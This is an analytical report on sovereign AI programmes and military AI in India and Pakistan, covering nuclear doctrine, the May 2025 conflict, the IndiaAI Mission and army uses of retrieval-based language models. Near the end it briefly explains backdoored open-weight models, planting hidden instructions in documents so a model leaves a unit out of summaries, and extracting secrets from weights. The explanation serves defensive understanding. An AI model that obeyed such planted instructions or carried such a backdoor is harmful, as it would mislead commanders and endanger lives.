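# Sovereign AI and defence in South Asia, and the security implications of national AGI programmes

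## The states, the rivalry and the meaning of sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence whose models, data and computing power a state can control and keep running without a foreign supplier's consent. India and Pakistan are both funding it, and their armed forces have begun to use it. The two countries have nuclear weapons, dispute a border and fought each other as recently as May 2025. Buying chips or developing a domestic language model, which elsewhere would mostly be industrial policy, can therefore affect nuclear security in South Asia. China also matters because it is India's larger rival and Pakistan's main arms supplier.

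### Three nuclear-armed neighbours

Pakistan was founded in 1947 as a homeland for the subcontinent's Muslims, and it has contested Kashmir with India ever since. Each country claims the whole region and holds part of it, and a military boundary called the Line of Control separates the parts. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) counts three wars between them before both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Kargil conflict followed in 1999, when Pakistani soldiers occupied heights on the Indian side of the line. Militarised crises followed in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. All five began with an attack by militants whom India linked to Pakistan, and since 2016 India has responded to such attacks with force.

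India and China dispute the high, remote border areas of eastern Ladakh and Aksai Chin. The political scientist Christopher Clary notes in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) that more than twenty soldiers died there in 2020 in clashes without firearms. Sood thinks this rivalry is more stable than the one between India and Pakistan, because both governments say they will not use nuclear weapons first and neither has reason to threaten the other's existence over Ladakh.

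But the two rivalries are connected. China supplied 80 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports in 2021–25, up from 73 per cent in the previous five years, and sent Pakistan 61 per cent of its own arms exports, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported by The Tribune. Sood, citing early assessments, writes that China also helped Pakistan with real-time information during the fighting of May 2025. He describes the region as part of a chain of loosely linked pairs that runs from the United States through China and India to Pakistan. On that view, a Chinese build-up against Washington can prompt an Indian one, which Pakistan then sees as a threat.

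India and Pakistan do not disclose the size of their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, India about 190 and Pakistan about 170. They also estimate that the Chinese and Indian stockpiles grew during 2025 while Pakistan's held steady.

### Why a conventional war could turn nuclear

India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, subject to conditions that the Prime Minister's Office (2003) published in an eight-point summary. India keeps the option of a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. It would also retaliate for a nuclear attack on "Indian forces anywhere", which includes Indian troops on Pakistani soil, and the retaliation would be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage". The summary makes no exception for an attack with a small nuclear weapon, and Sood confirms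 that India draws no distinction between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons. Rabia Akhtar, in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, argues that Indian political rhetoric since 2019 has weakened the credibility of the no-first-use pledge.

Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the National Command Authority, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said in a lecture that the Daily Times reported that Pakistan "does not adhere to the policy of no first use". Pakistan calls its policy full-spectrum deterrence. As Kidwai (2023) described it in *25 years of Yom Takbeer*, Pakistan holds strategic, operational and tactical weapons with ranges from zero metres to 2,750 kilometres, enough to reach all of India, and can choose to aim them at cities, military forces or troops on a battlefield. He said the policy was meant to check Cold Start, an Indian concept for quick, limited ground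 offensives into Pakistan.

The two doctrines are dangerous in combination. Suppose Indian armour crosses the border after a terrorist attack and Pakistan, losing ground, fires a short-range nuclear missile at the column. Pakistani commanders might regard this as a small defensive act on their own territory. Under Indian doctrine, it is a nuclear attack on Indian forces, and India would respond with massive retaliation. Kidwai has promised a "counter-massive retaliation" at least as severe. Each threat is meant to deter the other side from taking the step before it, and the threats may well work. But India cannot know how far it could go before Pakistan fired, and Pakistan prefers to leave that unclear because it believes ambiguity strengthens its deterrent.

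A conflict could also turn nuclear without an invasion. Both countries field dual-capable missiles and aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. A defender who sees such a missile coming cannot tell which kind it carries, and an attacker who bombs an air base for ordinary military reasons may damage part of the enemy's nuclear force. Kristensen and Korda assess that Indian conventional strikes in May 2025 hit air and missile bases with nuclear missions. Sood reports that American observers and Pakistani sources deny that the bases host nuclear assets. Both accounts could be right, since a base may have a nuclear role without storing warheads.

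Analysts disagree about how worried to be about escalation. Sood argues that since 1999 leaders on both sides have been more restrained, in word and in deed, than the Western cliché of a "nuclear flashpoint" suggests. Kristensen and Korda accept that both governments took deliberate steps in 2025 to keep the fighting conventional, but still call rapid and unexpected escalation a serious concern. The record of restraint is weaker evidence about the next crisis than about past ones, because India's responses to attacks have grown in scale with each crisis since 2016.

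### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack an Indian false-flag operation. Shortly after midnight on 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, some of them deep in Pakistan's heartland province of Punjab. It used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time. Pakistani fighters or ground-launched missiles probably brought down several Indian aircraft within hours, although the Stimson Center found no evidence that crewed aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace. Over the next nights the two countries attacked each other with drones for the first time. India's drones included Israeli-made models that attack radars.

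The fighting peaked on the night of 9–10 May. Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and India hit at least eleven sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, close enough to the capital to wake people there. On 10 May Pakistan's prime minister was reported to have called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but within hours it was denied that any meeting had been scheduled. That afternoon, after a night of American calls to both capitals, the two armies' directors of operations agreed to a ceasefire by telephone. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, a large share of them from shelling along the Line of Control. SIPRI (2026) counts the clash among six armed conflicts between states in 2025, twice the number in 2024.

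Much of this is still contested, and Clary, who finished the Stimson Center's account eighteen days after the ceasefire, says explicitly that the data were poor. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft. Clary found evidence for up to four, while Akhtar, writing two weeks earlier, stated five as a fact. India had neither confirmed nor denied any loss by 28 May 2025. Nobody outside the two air forces could say whether a Chinese air-to-air missile, a Chinese surface-to-air missile or Indian friendly fire was responsible. Pakistan also claimed to have destroyed part of an S-400, India's Russian-made air-defence system, but Clary found almost no support for that. He found that commercial satellite images largely support India's account of 10 May, since they show damage at most of the airbases India named. The governments also disagree about who brokered the ceasefire. The United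 States says it did, and Pakistan thanked it, but India insists that the two armies settled the matter between themselves.

### The layers of sovereign AI

AI systems depend on a stack of components, and a state can own some of them and rent or import the rest. At the bottom are chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. Data centres house the chips and supply them with power and network connections. Developers train a model on data, and users later feed more data into it. The model is the trained program, and applications are the tools that people use, such as a translation service or a targeting aid. *India AI Stack* (2026), a paper from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, instead treats energy as a separate layer and places data under models. Its figures show how uneven one country's control of the stack can be.

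| Layer | In Indian hands | In foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Domestic processor designs (SHAKTI, VEGA); ten approved semiconductor projects | The advanced AI processors now in use, from designers such as Nvidia and Google |
| Data centres | Publicly funded supercomputers and domestic operators | Large planned sites of Microsoft, Amazon and Google |
| Data | A national repository with 5,722 datasets in December 2025 | Not covered in the paper |
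| Models | Twelve models in development with state support | The external models on which India wants to depend less |
| Applications | Indian tools for farming, health, courts and weather | Global consumer products such as Siri and Alexa |

A data centre in India may still be controlled by a foreign company. The Press Information Bureau counts foreign investment as a gain for India because it keeps infrastructure within national jurisdiction. Google plans a one-gigawatt site in Visakhapatnam, slightly more than India's entire installed data-centre capacity of about 960 megawatts. Indian law will apply to the site, but Google will own it and is also subject to American law.

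A more useful test is what happens when a supplier cuts off access. An agency that uses a model through a foreign company's cloud loses it at once. If the model has open weights, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to run, the agency can keep running it on its own machines but loses access to the next version. Chips already installed also keep working until they wear out, though the agency can't get more. A state with no chip industry can therefore be fairly independent for a few years but quite dependent over ten. India is setting up a secure cluster of 3,000 advanced processors for what the government calls sovereign and strategic uses. Even these will almost certainly be of foreign design, since India's own AI chips are still in development.

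For armed forces, the answer also depends on what the system is used for. A headquarters that loses its translation software for a month is inconvenienced, but an air-defence network that loses a component during a four-day war may not recover in time.

### Specialised AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

Most discussion of "military AI" treats as one several technologies that have little in common beyond the name. Specialised machine learning has been in service the longest. Engineers train a program on many examples of one thing, such as radar returns or pictures of vehicles, until it can sort new ones. The program may be very good at that task but useless for any other, and it can be small enough to run inside a drone.

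General-purpose AI means a model that people can use for many tasks. It is usually a large language model, trained on very large amounts of text, which can summarise a report, translate an intercepted message, answer questions about a manual and write code. This range of uses makes it harder to test than a narrow system such as a radar classifier. A tester can measure how often the classifier mistakes a bird for a drone, but cannot list everything a staff officer might ask a language model. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical system able to do nearly any intellectual task that a human can. Definitions vary, and people would disagree about when somebody had built one.

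If a specialised program helped to shoot down drones in May 2025, that is not evidence that a language model would give sound advice to a general. A national language model does not amount to an AGI programme either. The public money described in the Press Information Bureau's paper goes largely to general-purpose AI and the computing behind it, whereas the guidance software in an attack drone needs neither a giant model nor a national computing cluster. Sovereign AI programmes therefore contribute to weapons less directly than the term "sovereign AI" suggests, mostly through shared chips, trained people and the software used in headquarters.

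SIPRI researchers, in a project with the United Nations, have argued that advances in civilian AI could also undermine peace, and that the security debate neglected this risk for years while concentrating on autonomous weapons.

Very little is public about the use of AI in nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems. They add that analysts assume it does supporting work, such as maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring, and has no part in launch decisions. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking that assumption. Dawn reported Kidwai as saying that emerging technologies will make Pakistan's nuclear programme stronger, but quoted no details of which technologies or how.

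### Five grades of evidence

Most claims about AI in South Asian defence come from armed forces, ministries and vendors, and each has reasons to make a system sound finished. It helps to grade every claim by the evidence for it.

- **Announced:** a government, a force or a company has stated a plan, a purchase or a capability. India's 3,000-processor cluster was at this grade in February 2026.
- **Demonstrated:** the system has worked in a trial or at an exhibition, normally under conditions that its developer chose.
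- **Fielded:** ordinary units hold the system and use it in their regular duties.
- **Used in combat:** a force has employed it against an enemy. Indian claims about AI in May 2025 are claims of this grade.
- **Independently measured:** someone without a stake in the result has tested how well it performs and has published the method.

A military system can be demonstrated long before it enters service. Pakistan's Ababeel missile, which is meant to carry several warheads, has succeeded in only a handful of tests, more than six years apart. Kristensen and Korda think it unlikely that the missile was operational in January 2026.

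Combat use does not establish that a weapon worked. Debris on Indian soil shows that Pakistan fired Chinese PL-15 missiles in May 2025, but the two sides still disagree about whether any of them hit. The grades also don't form a strict sequence, because outsiders can test a commercial language model thoroughly before any army uses it. Independent measurement is the rarest grade for military AI because outsiders have little to examine. A commercial satellite can photograph the crater from a missile strike, but software that ranks targets or filters radar tracks leaves only logs, which the armed forces keep.

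## How India's national AI programme supplies its armed forces

The IndiaAI Mission is a civilian programme run by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Its declared aims include cheaper computing for researchers, models that handle Indian languages and better public services. Its link to the armed forces is indirect. The government subsidises computing time, private developers use it to train models, and the Ministry of Defence then arranges for some of those developers to adapt their work to military needs. The first two steps have happened and are reasonably well documented. As of late November 2026, the third consisted mostly of talks and one memorandum.

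### Public money and shared chips

The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million). Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* breaks the sum down into components, none of which is for defence. The "foundation models" among them are large general models that others can adapt to particular tasks.

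| Component | ₹ crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44% |
| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 19% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 9% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 7% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The government has been slow to spend the money. Budget documents cited by the Financial Express show actual spending of ₹19.25 crore in the year to March 2025. The government set aside ₹2,000 crore for the following year but later cut the estimate to ₹800 crore. It allocated ₹1,000 crore for the year to March 2027. If the ministry spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of the programme's outlay in three of its five years.

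Most of the computing in the national pool belongs to private Indian companies, which import foreign chips and supply computing time under contract. Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta and about a dozen others have won bids to supply time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI training. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the average lowest bid over the first three rounds at nearly ₹115 per GPU per hour, and the lowest bid for Nvidia's H100 at around ₹140. Approved users pay about ₹65 an hour, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), and the state covers the rest.

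Sources differ on how many GPUs the pool contains. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics, gave parliament a figure of 38,231 in March 2026. The Financial Express reports more than 45,000 by June, while a page on the government's Digital India website, updated in November, still gives "more than 38 thousand". The higher figure may well be right, but it isn't backed by an exact count from a minister, as the lower one is. The Financial Express also reports that in February the mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, expected roughly 100,000 by the end of the year. The latest bidding round would add 10,000, bringing the pool to little more than half of that target.

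Weak demand now seems to be a bigger problem than a shortage of chips. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that uptake of GPUs in India was too low, and that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell GPU time abroad. The ministry also changed the terms of the latest round, so it will now buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders itself and allocate it to applicants. The Financial Express quotes a report that nearly 80 per cent of the mission's GPUs are unused. It also summarises an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, which finds that few Indian start-ups train models and that the big Indian IT companies prefer global clouds.

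The official count of approved computing time supports the same conclusion. The news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the mission had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. A pool of 38,000 GPUs could deliver that in about ten days. The count probably leaves out the largest training runs, since press figures for the developer Sarvam's grant alone imply about 18 million GPU-hours. With Sarvam's hours added, the total would take the full pool about a month.

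Spare capacity of this kind is of limited use to the armed forces, which are unlikely to put classified data on machines shared with start-ups and so need computers under state control. Besides the secure 3,000-processor cluster mentioned above, the government has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second) for a state data centre in Delhi. The purchase order is a firmer commitment than an announcement, but it does not mean that the system is running.

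### Twelve developers and twenty models

More than 500 teams applied to build models with state support, and the ministry chose twelve in two phases. The largest award it announced in September 2025 went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* puts the award at ₹988 crore, equal to half of the mission's budget for foundation models. BharatGen plans multilingual models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models with more parameters are usually more capable and more expensive to run.

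The other winners have narrower aims. Fractal Analytics is working on models for step-by-step reasoning in science and medicine, Tech Mahindra on Indian languages, Intellihealth on brain signals and Shodh AI on materials research. Most of this work has no obvious military purpose. By March 2026, government bodies accounted for 78 of the 190 projects with subsidised computing, but the published breakdown does not separate military bodies from civilian ones.

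By August 2026 the government had approved 20 model proposals from these developers. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. Prasada told parliament that the applicants keep the intellectual property. The state therefore pays part of a model's cost without owning it, and its control depends on Indian law, contracts and its importance as a customer. If a developer publishes the weights, the armed forces can also run a copy without asking permission.

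Socket AI has released EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model that handles mathematics, coding and more than 100 languages. ZenteiQ has released two smaller models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B. S. Krishnan, the electronics ministry's top civil servant, stressed that organisations can run all three on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. This matters more to a military user than size, because a model that fits on a few local machines can work where a cloud service cannot. However, ZenteiQ trained the Dhīr models on Google's cloud, so India needed a foreign company's help to make them, though it does not need that company to run them.

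### Sarvam, from subsidy to the joint staff

Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, first received subsidised chips and then reached a defence agreement. The government selected it on 26 April 2025 to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. The unofficial site veda.ng relays press reports of a ₹98.68 crore subsidy towards a bill of ₹246.71 crore for using 4,096 H100s over six months. This information is third-hand, but the figures are consistent with the programme's usual terms. The subsidy is 40 per cent of the bill, the share that the mission normally offers, and the bill works out at just under ₹140 per GPU-hour, the H100 price in Business Standard.

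Sarvam presented its models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and has released two of them as open-weight models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar says the company trained the larger one from scratch, without starting from another developer's weights (Asianet Newsable, *Govt Finds No Misuse of IndiaAI Mission Support Given to Sarvam AI*). *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the state is now supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model.

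Military interest followed within weeks of the summit. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) cites an April report in the Economic Times that Sarvam and other start-ups were in advanced talks with the Ministry of Defence about a ₹300 crore centre for military AI. In May officials described talks with Sarvam and BharatGen, and *India Eyes Homegrown AI for Defence* (Priyadarshini, 2026) quotes one official who wanted "an Indian version of Palantir as soon as possible". Palantir is an American company whose software merges battlefield and intelligence data for commanders. The comparison suggests that the ministry wants an integrated system more than a chatbot.

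On 27 October 2026 Sarvam announced a five-year memorandum of understanding with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), the joint headquarters of the army, navy and air force. Sarvam is to design, develop and deploy AI applications for operations, training and decision support, and to provide technical support. All three services will have access to the same foundation models, mapping and perception systems, and software for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Sarvam's defence division, Chanakya, will do the work, using the company's 105-billion-parameter model among others. Sarvam describes Chanakya as firewalled from its other business, but it is unclear from press accounts what the firewall separates or who checks it.

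Sarvam's stated focus areas go well beyond office work. They include target acquisition and data fusion (combining reports from different sensors into one picture) across the sensor-to-shooter chain, the steps from detecting a target to firing at it. The company says humans will retain oversight of operational decisions. That could mean that an officer must approve each target or only that an officer can stop the system, a large difference when decisions must be made within minutes.

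The memorandum does not appear to have brought any money or orders so far. Hindustan Times, Das and Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) all report its terms without mentioning a price, a quantity or a purchase. They call it an umbrella framework under which HQ IDS will "facilitate" projects. Presumably each service will still have to define what it wants, test it and find the funds. Sarvam's military work counts as announced on the previous section's scale of evidence. Anyone can examine the company's models, but that does not mean that a military unit uses them.

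### The armed forces' own route

The Ministry of Defence also pays for AI directly. Its research arm, the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), develops AI systems in its own laboratories. The Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, sets the direction, and the Defence AI Project Agency turns it into projects.

The ministry funds smaller companies through a grant scheme called Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), which has a branch called ADITI for larger awards in critical technologies. Usually, one of the armed services sets out a problem and companies compete for a grant to solve it. Developers under the IndiaAI Mission build a general model and then look for users, whereas iDEX developers have a customer from the start, which should make it more likely that somebody uses their work. But a small grant-funded firm will struggle to pay for training a large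 model.

Neuralix AI, a start-up in the state of Karnataka, built a large language model for defence work under the second round of ADITI. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh unveiled it at the Chanakya Defence Dialogue, a conference. The Defense Post's *Neuralix AI Fires Up India’s Military Tech Revolution With Homegrown Defense AI* calls it India's first fully indigenous AI platform for defence. The short article gives no model size, test result or military user, so it is evidence of little beyond a public launch. It also doesn't define "fully indigenous", which could mean that Neuralix trained the model from scratch or that Indian software was built around weights from elsewhere.

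Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that defence bodies were already developing their own air-gapped language models, including versions that run on devices in the field, when the government asked them to review how they could use the IndiaAI models. Using the IndiaAI models could save the services from paying twice for the same general abilities. It could also leave them with several incompatible systems, which is presumably why the October memorandum stresses models that all three services share.

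### A rule against foreign frontier models

Unnamed officials told Business Standard in November 2026 that the government was likely to push critical sectors such as defence and aerospace towards Indian models. One said this could include asking critical departments, in New Delhi and in the states, to completely avoid foreign companies' agents and frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), though this was not yet a rule.

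The proposal also seems inconsistent with current practice. Krishnan has said that government departments already use open-weight models because these keep data in the country, and has called for "a judicious mix" of domestic and foreign technology. A ban might cover only services that run in a foreign company's cloud, or every model of foreign origin, including a copy on an Indian army server. The narrower ban would change little for a headquarters that works offline, but the broader one could deprive it of the best software it can legally run.

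The ban would do little harm if Indian models were nearly as good as foreign ones. An official told Business Standard that some had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name the models, the test or the rivals, so the claim cannot be matched with published scores on any standard test. "Up to" also means that the figure applies, at best, to the strongest model on its most favourable test.

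Comparing Indian AI capacity with that of rivals can produce almost any percentage, depending on the test. *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026) reports that Fathom R1, a 14-billion-parameter Indian model, beat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek at contest mathematics. By that measure, an Indian model has more than 100 per cent of its rivals' capacity. Yet Waslekar and colleagues cite it as a lone exception in a country they consider largely absent from advanced scientific AI.

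Even if the 80 per cent is well defined, a model that reaches it can make far more mistakes than the leader. Suppose the best foreign model answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and a domestic one answers 76. The domestic model has 80 per cent of the leader's score but makes 24 mistakes, against the leader's 5. An intelligence officer who has to find those mistakes may lose more time than the model saves.

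Other officials have made more modest claims. In NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, Krishnan says Sarvam's frontier model "will come in due course", which implies that its present model is not one. An official who favoured an Indian foundation model conceded to Priyadarshini in May that the country was still behind. Both had good reason to praise the programme, so their admissions deserve more weight than an anonymous percentage.

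### The case for control

The argument officials make most often concerns data. When a ministry uses a proprietary model through a foreign company's service, it sends its questions and documents to that company's computers. Krishnan has warned that the data may leave India and that the developer may then use it to train its models. Even harmless-looking questions from a military user could be revealing. An observer who saw a series of queries about high-altitude bridges, for example, might work out where an army expects to move.

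Suppliers also decide what customers may do with their products. In early 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, entered a public dispute with the Pentagon because it objected to the use of its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Claude had reportedly been used in active American military operations. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic asked a judge to suspend the label.

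Business Today presents India's plans for military AI as a way to avoid such dependence. This inference is reasonable, since a company that resists its own government's demands could resist a foreign government's too, with less to lose, and Washington could turn against a supplier for reasons unrelated to India. But the magazine draws the link itself and quotes no Indian official who names the dispute as a motive. India's AI mission also began two years before the dispute.

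An Indian supplier would have much less room to refuse, since it works under Indian law and depends on the government for subsidies and contracts. That appeals to the Ministry of Defence. But if an Indian model replaces a foreign one that came with conditions, such as those Anthropic set on autonomous weapons, only the ministry's own rules and the courts limit how the armed forces use it.

Waslekar and colleagues argue more broadly that India's strategy has concentrated on applications for economic development and left the country dependent on infrastructure and underlying models from abroad. They want national security to become an explicit aim of AI policy, with DRDO represented on a council under the prime minister. Their criticism is consistent with the mission's budget, which benefits the military at most indirectly.

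### Chips, data and procurement

Domestic models still run on imported chips. Krishnan says that the mission never relied on Nvidia alone, and its suppliers also offer processors from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. This variety helps if one company raises its prices or runs short, but it offers little protection against US export restrictions because all five companies are American. Two Nvidia chip models also made up about 77 per cent of the GPUs in the first bidding round. Manufacturing is another bottleneck. According to the Digital India website, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", which it does not name.

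Krishnan expects no significant harm from American limits on chip exports because he thinks Washington sees India as a trusted partner. He may be right, since India joined Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on technology supply chains, in February 2026. But his forecast relies on American goodwill, which sovereign AI is supposed to make unnecessary. To reduce its dependence on foreign chips, India approved a second semiconductor programme in July 2026 worth ₹127,500 crore, about twelve times the outlay of its AI mission. Twelve chip projects have approval under the first programme, and three have begun commercial production.

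Military data may be harder to obtain than chips. AIKosh, the mission's public repository, held more than 14,000 datasets by July 2026, but radar recordings, submarine sounds and patrol reports are too sensitive to publish there. The services keep such material secret, often in formats suited to their own equipment. Some of it is scarce because wars are rare, and data from past wars may not resemble the next one. Training a language model on large amounts of Hindi and English text does not teach it to tell a decoy from a missile launcher.

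According to Business Today, the planners of the proposed ₹300 crore centre want systems that learn from Indian terrain, climate and operations. They say the main need is industrial-scale data processing, which goes well beyond language models. Under the October memorandum, lessons from one service's projects would feed into the next. Press accounts do not say whether Sarvam will receive classified data to train on, or where it would do the training.

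Procurement is the slowest part. Sarvam showed its models in February 2026, the talks about a defence centre became public in April, and the memorandum came in October, still without a reported order. Eight months is quick for military purchasing but long in a field where developers replace their best models several times a year. By the time a service has specified, tested and bought an application, the model inside it may be well out of date. Engineers can reduce this problem by building applications that let the services swap in newer models, but the services would then need staff who can retest the system after each change.

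### The case for adapting foreign models

Critics of a domestic-only policy can point to Sarvam's business. In November 2026 the company launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, as well as Google's Gemma. The models run in India on GPUs that Kumar says Sarvam bought without government support. Many people objected that a company given public money to build an indigenous model was selling Chinese ones. Krishnan replied that he saw no misuse, that AI companies need revenue, and that the government itself uses open-weight models.

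His defence concedes much of the opposing argument. A foreign model on a department's own machines keeps working if the supplier cuts off access, and it keeps the department's data in India. The supplier also has little practical means of enforcing conditions on a secret military network, and the developer has already paid for the training. Sarvam's computing bill was reportedly ₹246.71 crore for six months of GPU time, excluding salaries and data, and the government does not yet call the resulting model frontier. India could spend such sums on military data, testing and secure computers instead.

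Fathom R1, the Indian model that beat OpenAI and DeepSeek at contest mathematics, also supports this view. According to its developer Fractal's release notes, it is an adaptation of an open-weight DeepSeek model, and the extra training cost $499. The result, which advocates of technological sovereignty cite as proof of Indian talent, probably does show talent at adapting a model, but it depended on Chinese weights.

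An army still has good reasons to hesitate before using an open-weight model. The weights are billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret well enough to rule out a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code when certain words appear. Given India's rivalry with China, an Indian commander would need strong evidence before trusting a Chinese model with intelligence or targeting, and passing ordinary tests would not be enough. An American open-weight model such as Gemma reduces that worry but does not remove it.

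Developers may also stop releasing models for free, and only a country with people who had trained large models could then replace its ageing copies. This is the best argument for funding Sarvam and BharatGen even while their models trail the leaders, because their teams gain experience that India cannot get by downloading models. It justifies keeping a few capable teams at work, but not making every critical department use their models in the meantime. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan doubt that the current policy will create even that much expertise. They argue that India should judge its progress by the industry that grows up around the selected companies, not by the number of companies or GPUs it supports.

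For translation, summaries and other headquarters work, a foreign open-weight model on an air-gapped network would probably give the armed forces most of the control that officials want, at lower cost. Targeting carries more risk because errors or sabotage could kill people, but using an Indian model would not by itself rule out either. Waslekar and colleagues propose compulsory national security reports on all models, Indian or imported. The testing would need funding, and the IndiaAI Mission has ₹20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI over five years, less than a tenth of the reported bill for Sarvam's GPUs.

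## What general-purpose AI does in Indian military service

Most of the general-purpose AI the Indian Army has shown publicly does office work. EKAM, the army's main AI service, offers chat, translation, summaries and document drafting on an air-gapped network, according to Millennium Post's *Indian Army showcases dual-use AI technologies at India AI Summit*.

The army also wants AI to answer questions from secret files and to advise commanders near the border. A wrong answer does more harm in those uses, and the person receiving it has less time to check it.

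### From a question to a draft answer

A newly trained language model contains much general information but nothing about a particular brigade's orders, stocks or maps. Engineers usually supply these details through retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a store of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. ZenteiQ's small Dhīr models are meant for such "document-grounded" work in defence and other fields, according to ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Releaseas Indigenous Foundation Models EKA-1, Dhīr 2B And Dhīr 5B* (2026).

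Suppose a logistics officer wants to know whether a loaded tank transporter can cross a certain bridge. A typical system would work in four steps.

1. Before anyone asks anything, staff copy the headquarters' documents onto the closed network, and software cuts them into passages of a few hundred words. A small model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
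2. When the officer types the question, the same small model converts it into numbers too. The software compares them with those of every passage and picks out the closest few. A question about a "weight limit" can therefore find a report that mentions only "maximum axle load".
3. The software puts the question and the chosen passages into one prompt, and the language model drafts an answer, ideally with a reference to the passage behind each statement.
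4. The officer opens those passages and checks that they support the answer.

Staff can add a new order to the index in minutes without retraining the model, which takes much longer. Naresh Singh, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Mishra (*Large language models*, 2024) that an offline model needs retraining only at intervals. Before staff can index paper records, software has to convert the scans into text. Sarvam sells a tool for this that handles forms and handwriting, according to Mint's *Sarvam to build defence AI for Indian Armed Forces*. If the tool misreads a digit in an old bridge survey, the wrong figure goes into the index and later answers may repeat it.

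### How the answers go wrong

A language model produces likely text, whether or not the documents support it. If no passage gives the bridge's limit, the model may supply a plausible figure for a bridge of that type. Retrieval makes invented figures rarer, and references make them easier to catch. But the model can also cite a real passage for a claim it does not contain, and the officer will notice only by reading the passage.

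An answer that matches its source can still be out of date. The search ranks passages by similarity of meaning, so a survey from before a flood may rank above one from after it unless the search also takes dates into account. An air-gapped network may not have the newer survey at all, because someone has to carry it over from another system.

An air gap keeps intruders out, but it does not stop staff from loading a false document themselves. Tarun Wig, who runs the Delhi company Innefu Labs, told Mishra that offline models can use verifiable open-source intelligence to report on events in real time. Intelligence staff would presumably also want to search captured papers and intercepted messages. An enemy who expects this can plant false reports, or hide an instruction for the model in a document, such as to leave a certain unit out of every summary. The model receives instructions and evidence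 as one stream of text, and developers have found no reliable way to make it keep them apart.

Secrets can also leak between users of the same system. If developers train a model on secret files, some of the content stays in the weights, and a user without clearance may be able to extract it. Leaving the secrets in the document store is safer, with search software that checks each user's clearance before passing anything to the model. These checks are especially important because the army is developing a single platform for operational, intelligence, logistics and training applications, according to NewsDrum's *Army rolling out AI applications to boost combat capabilities*. But checking clearance for individual documents doesn't solve the whole problem. Ten reports on fuel deliveries may each be harmless and still reveal the date of an offensive when a model combines them. The summary would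 then need a higher classification than any of its sources, but it would have no label for the software to check.

### Why an officer's check may fail

These faults would matter less if officers caught them, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes that less likely. People may follow wrong advice despite having contrary evidence, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The bias gets worse when the system performs well. An officer who has opened fifty references and found them all correct will probably not open the fifty-first, especially in the middle of the night.

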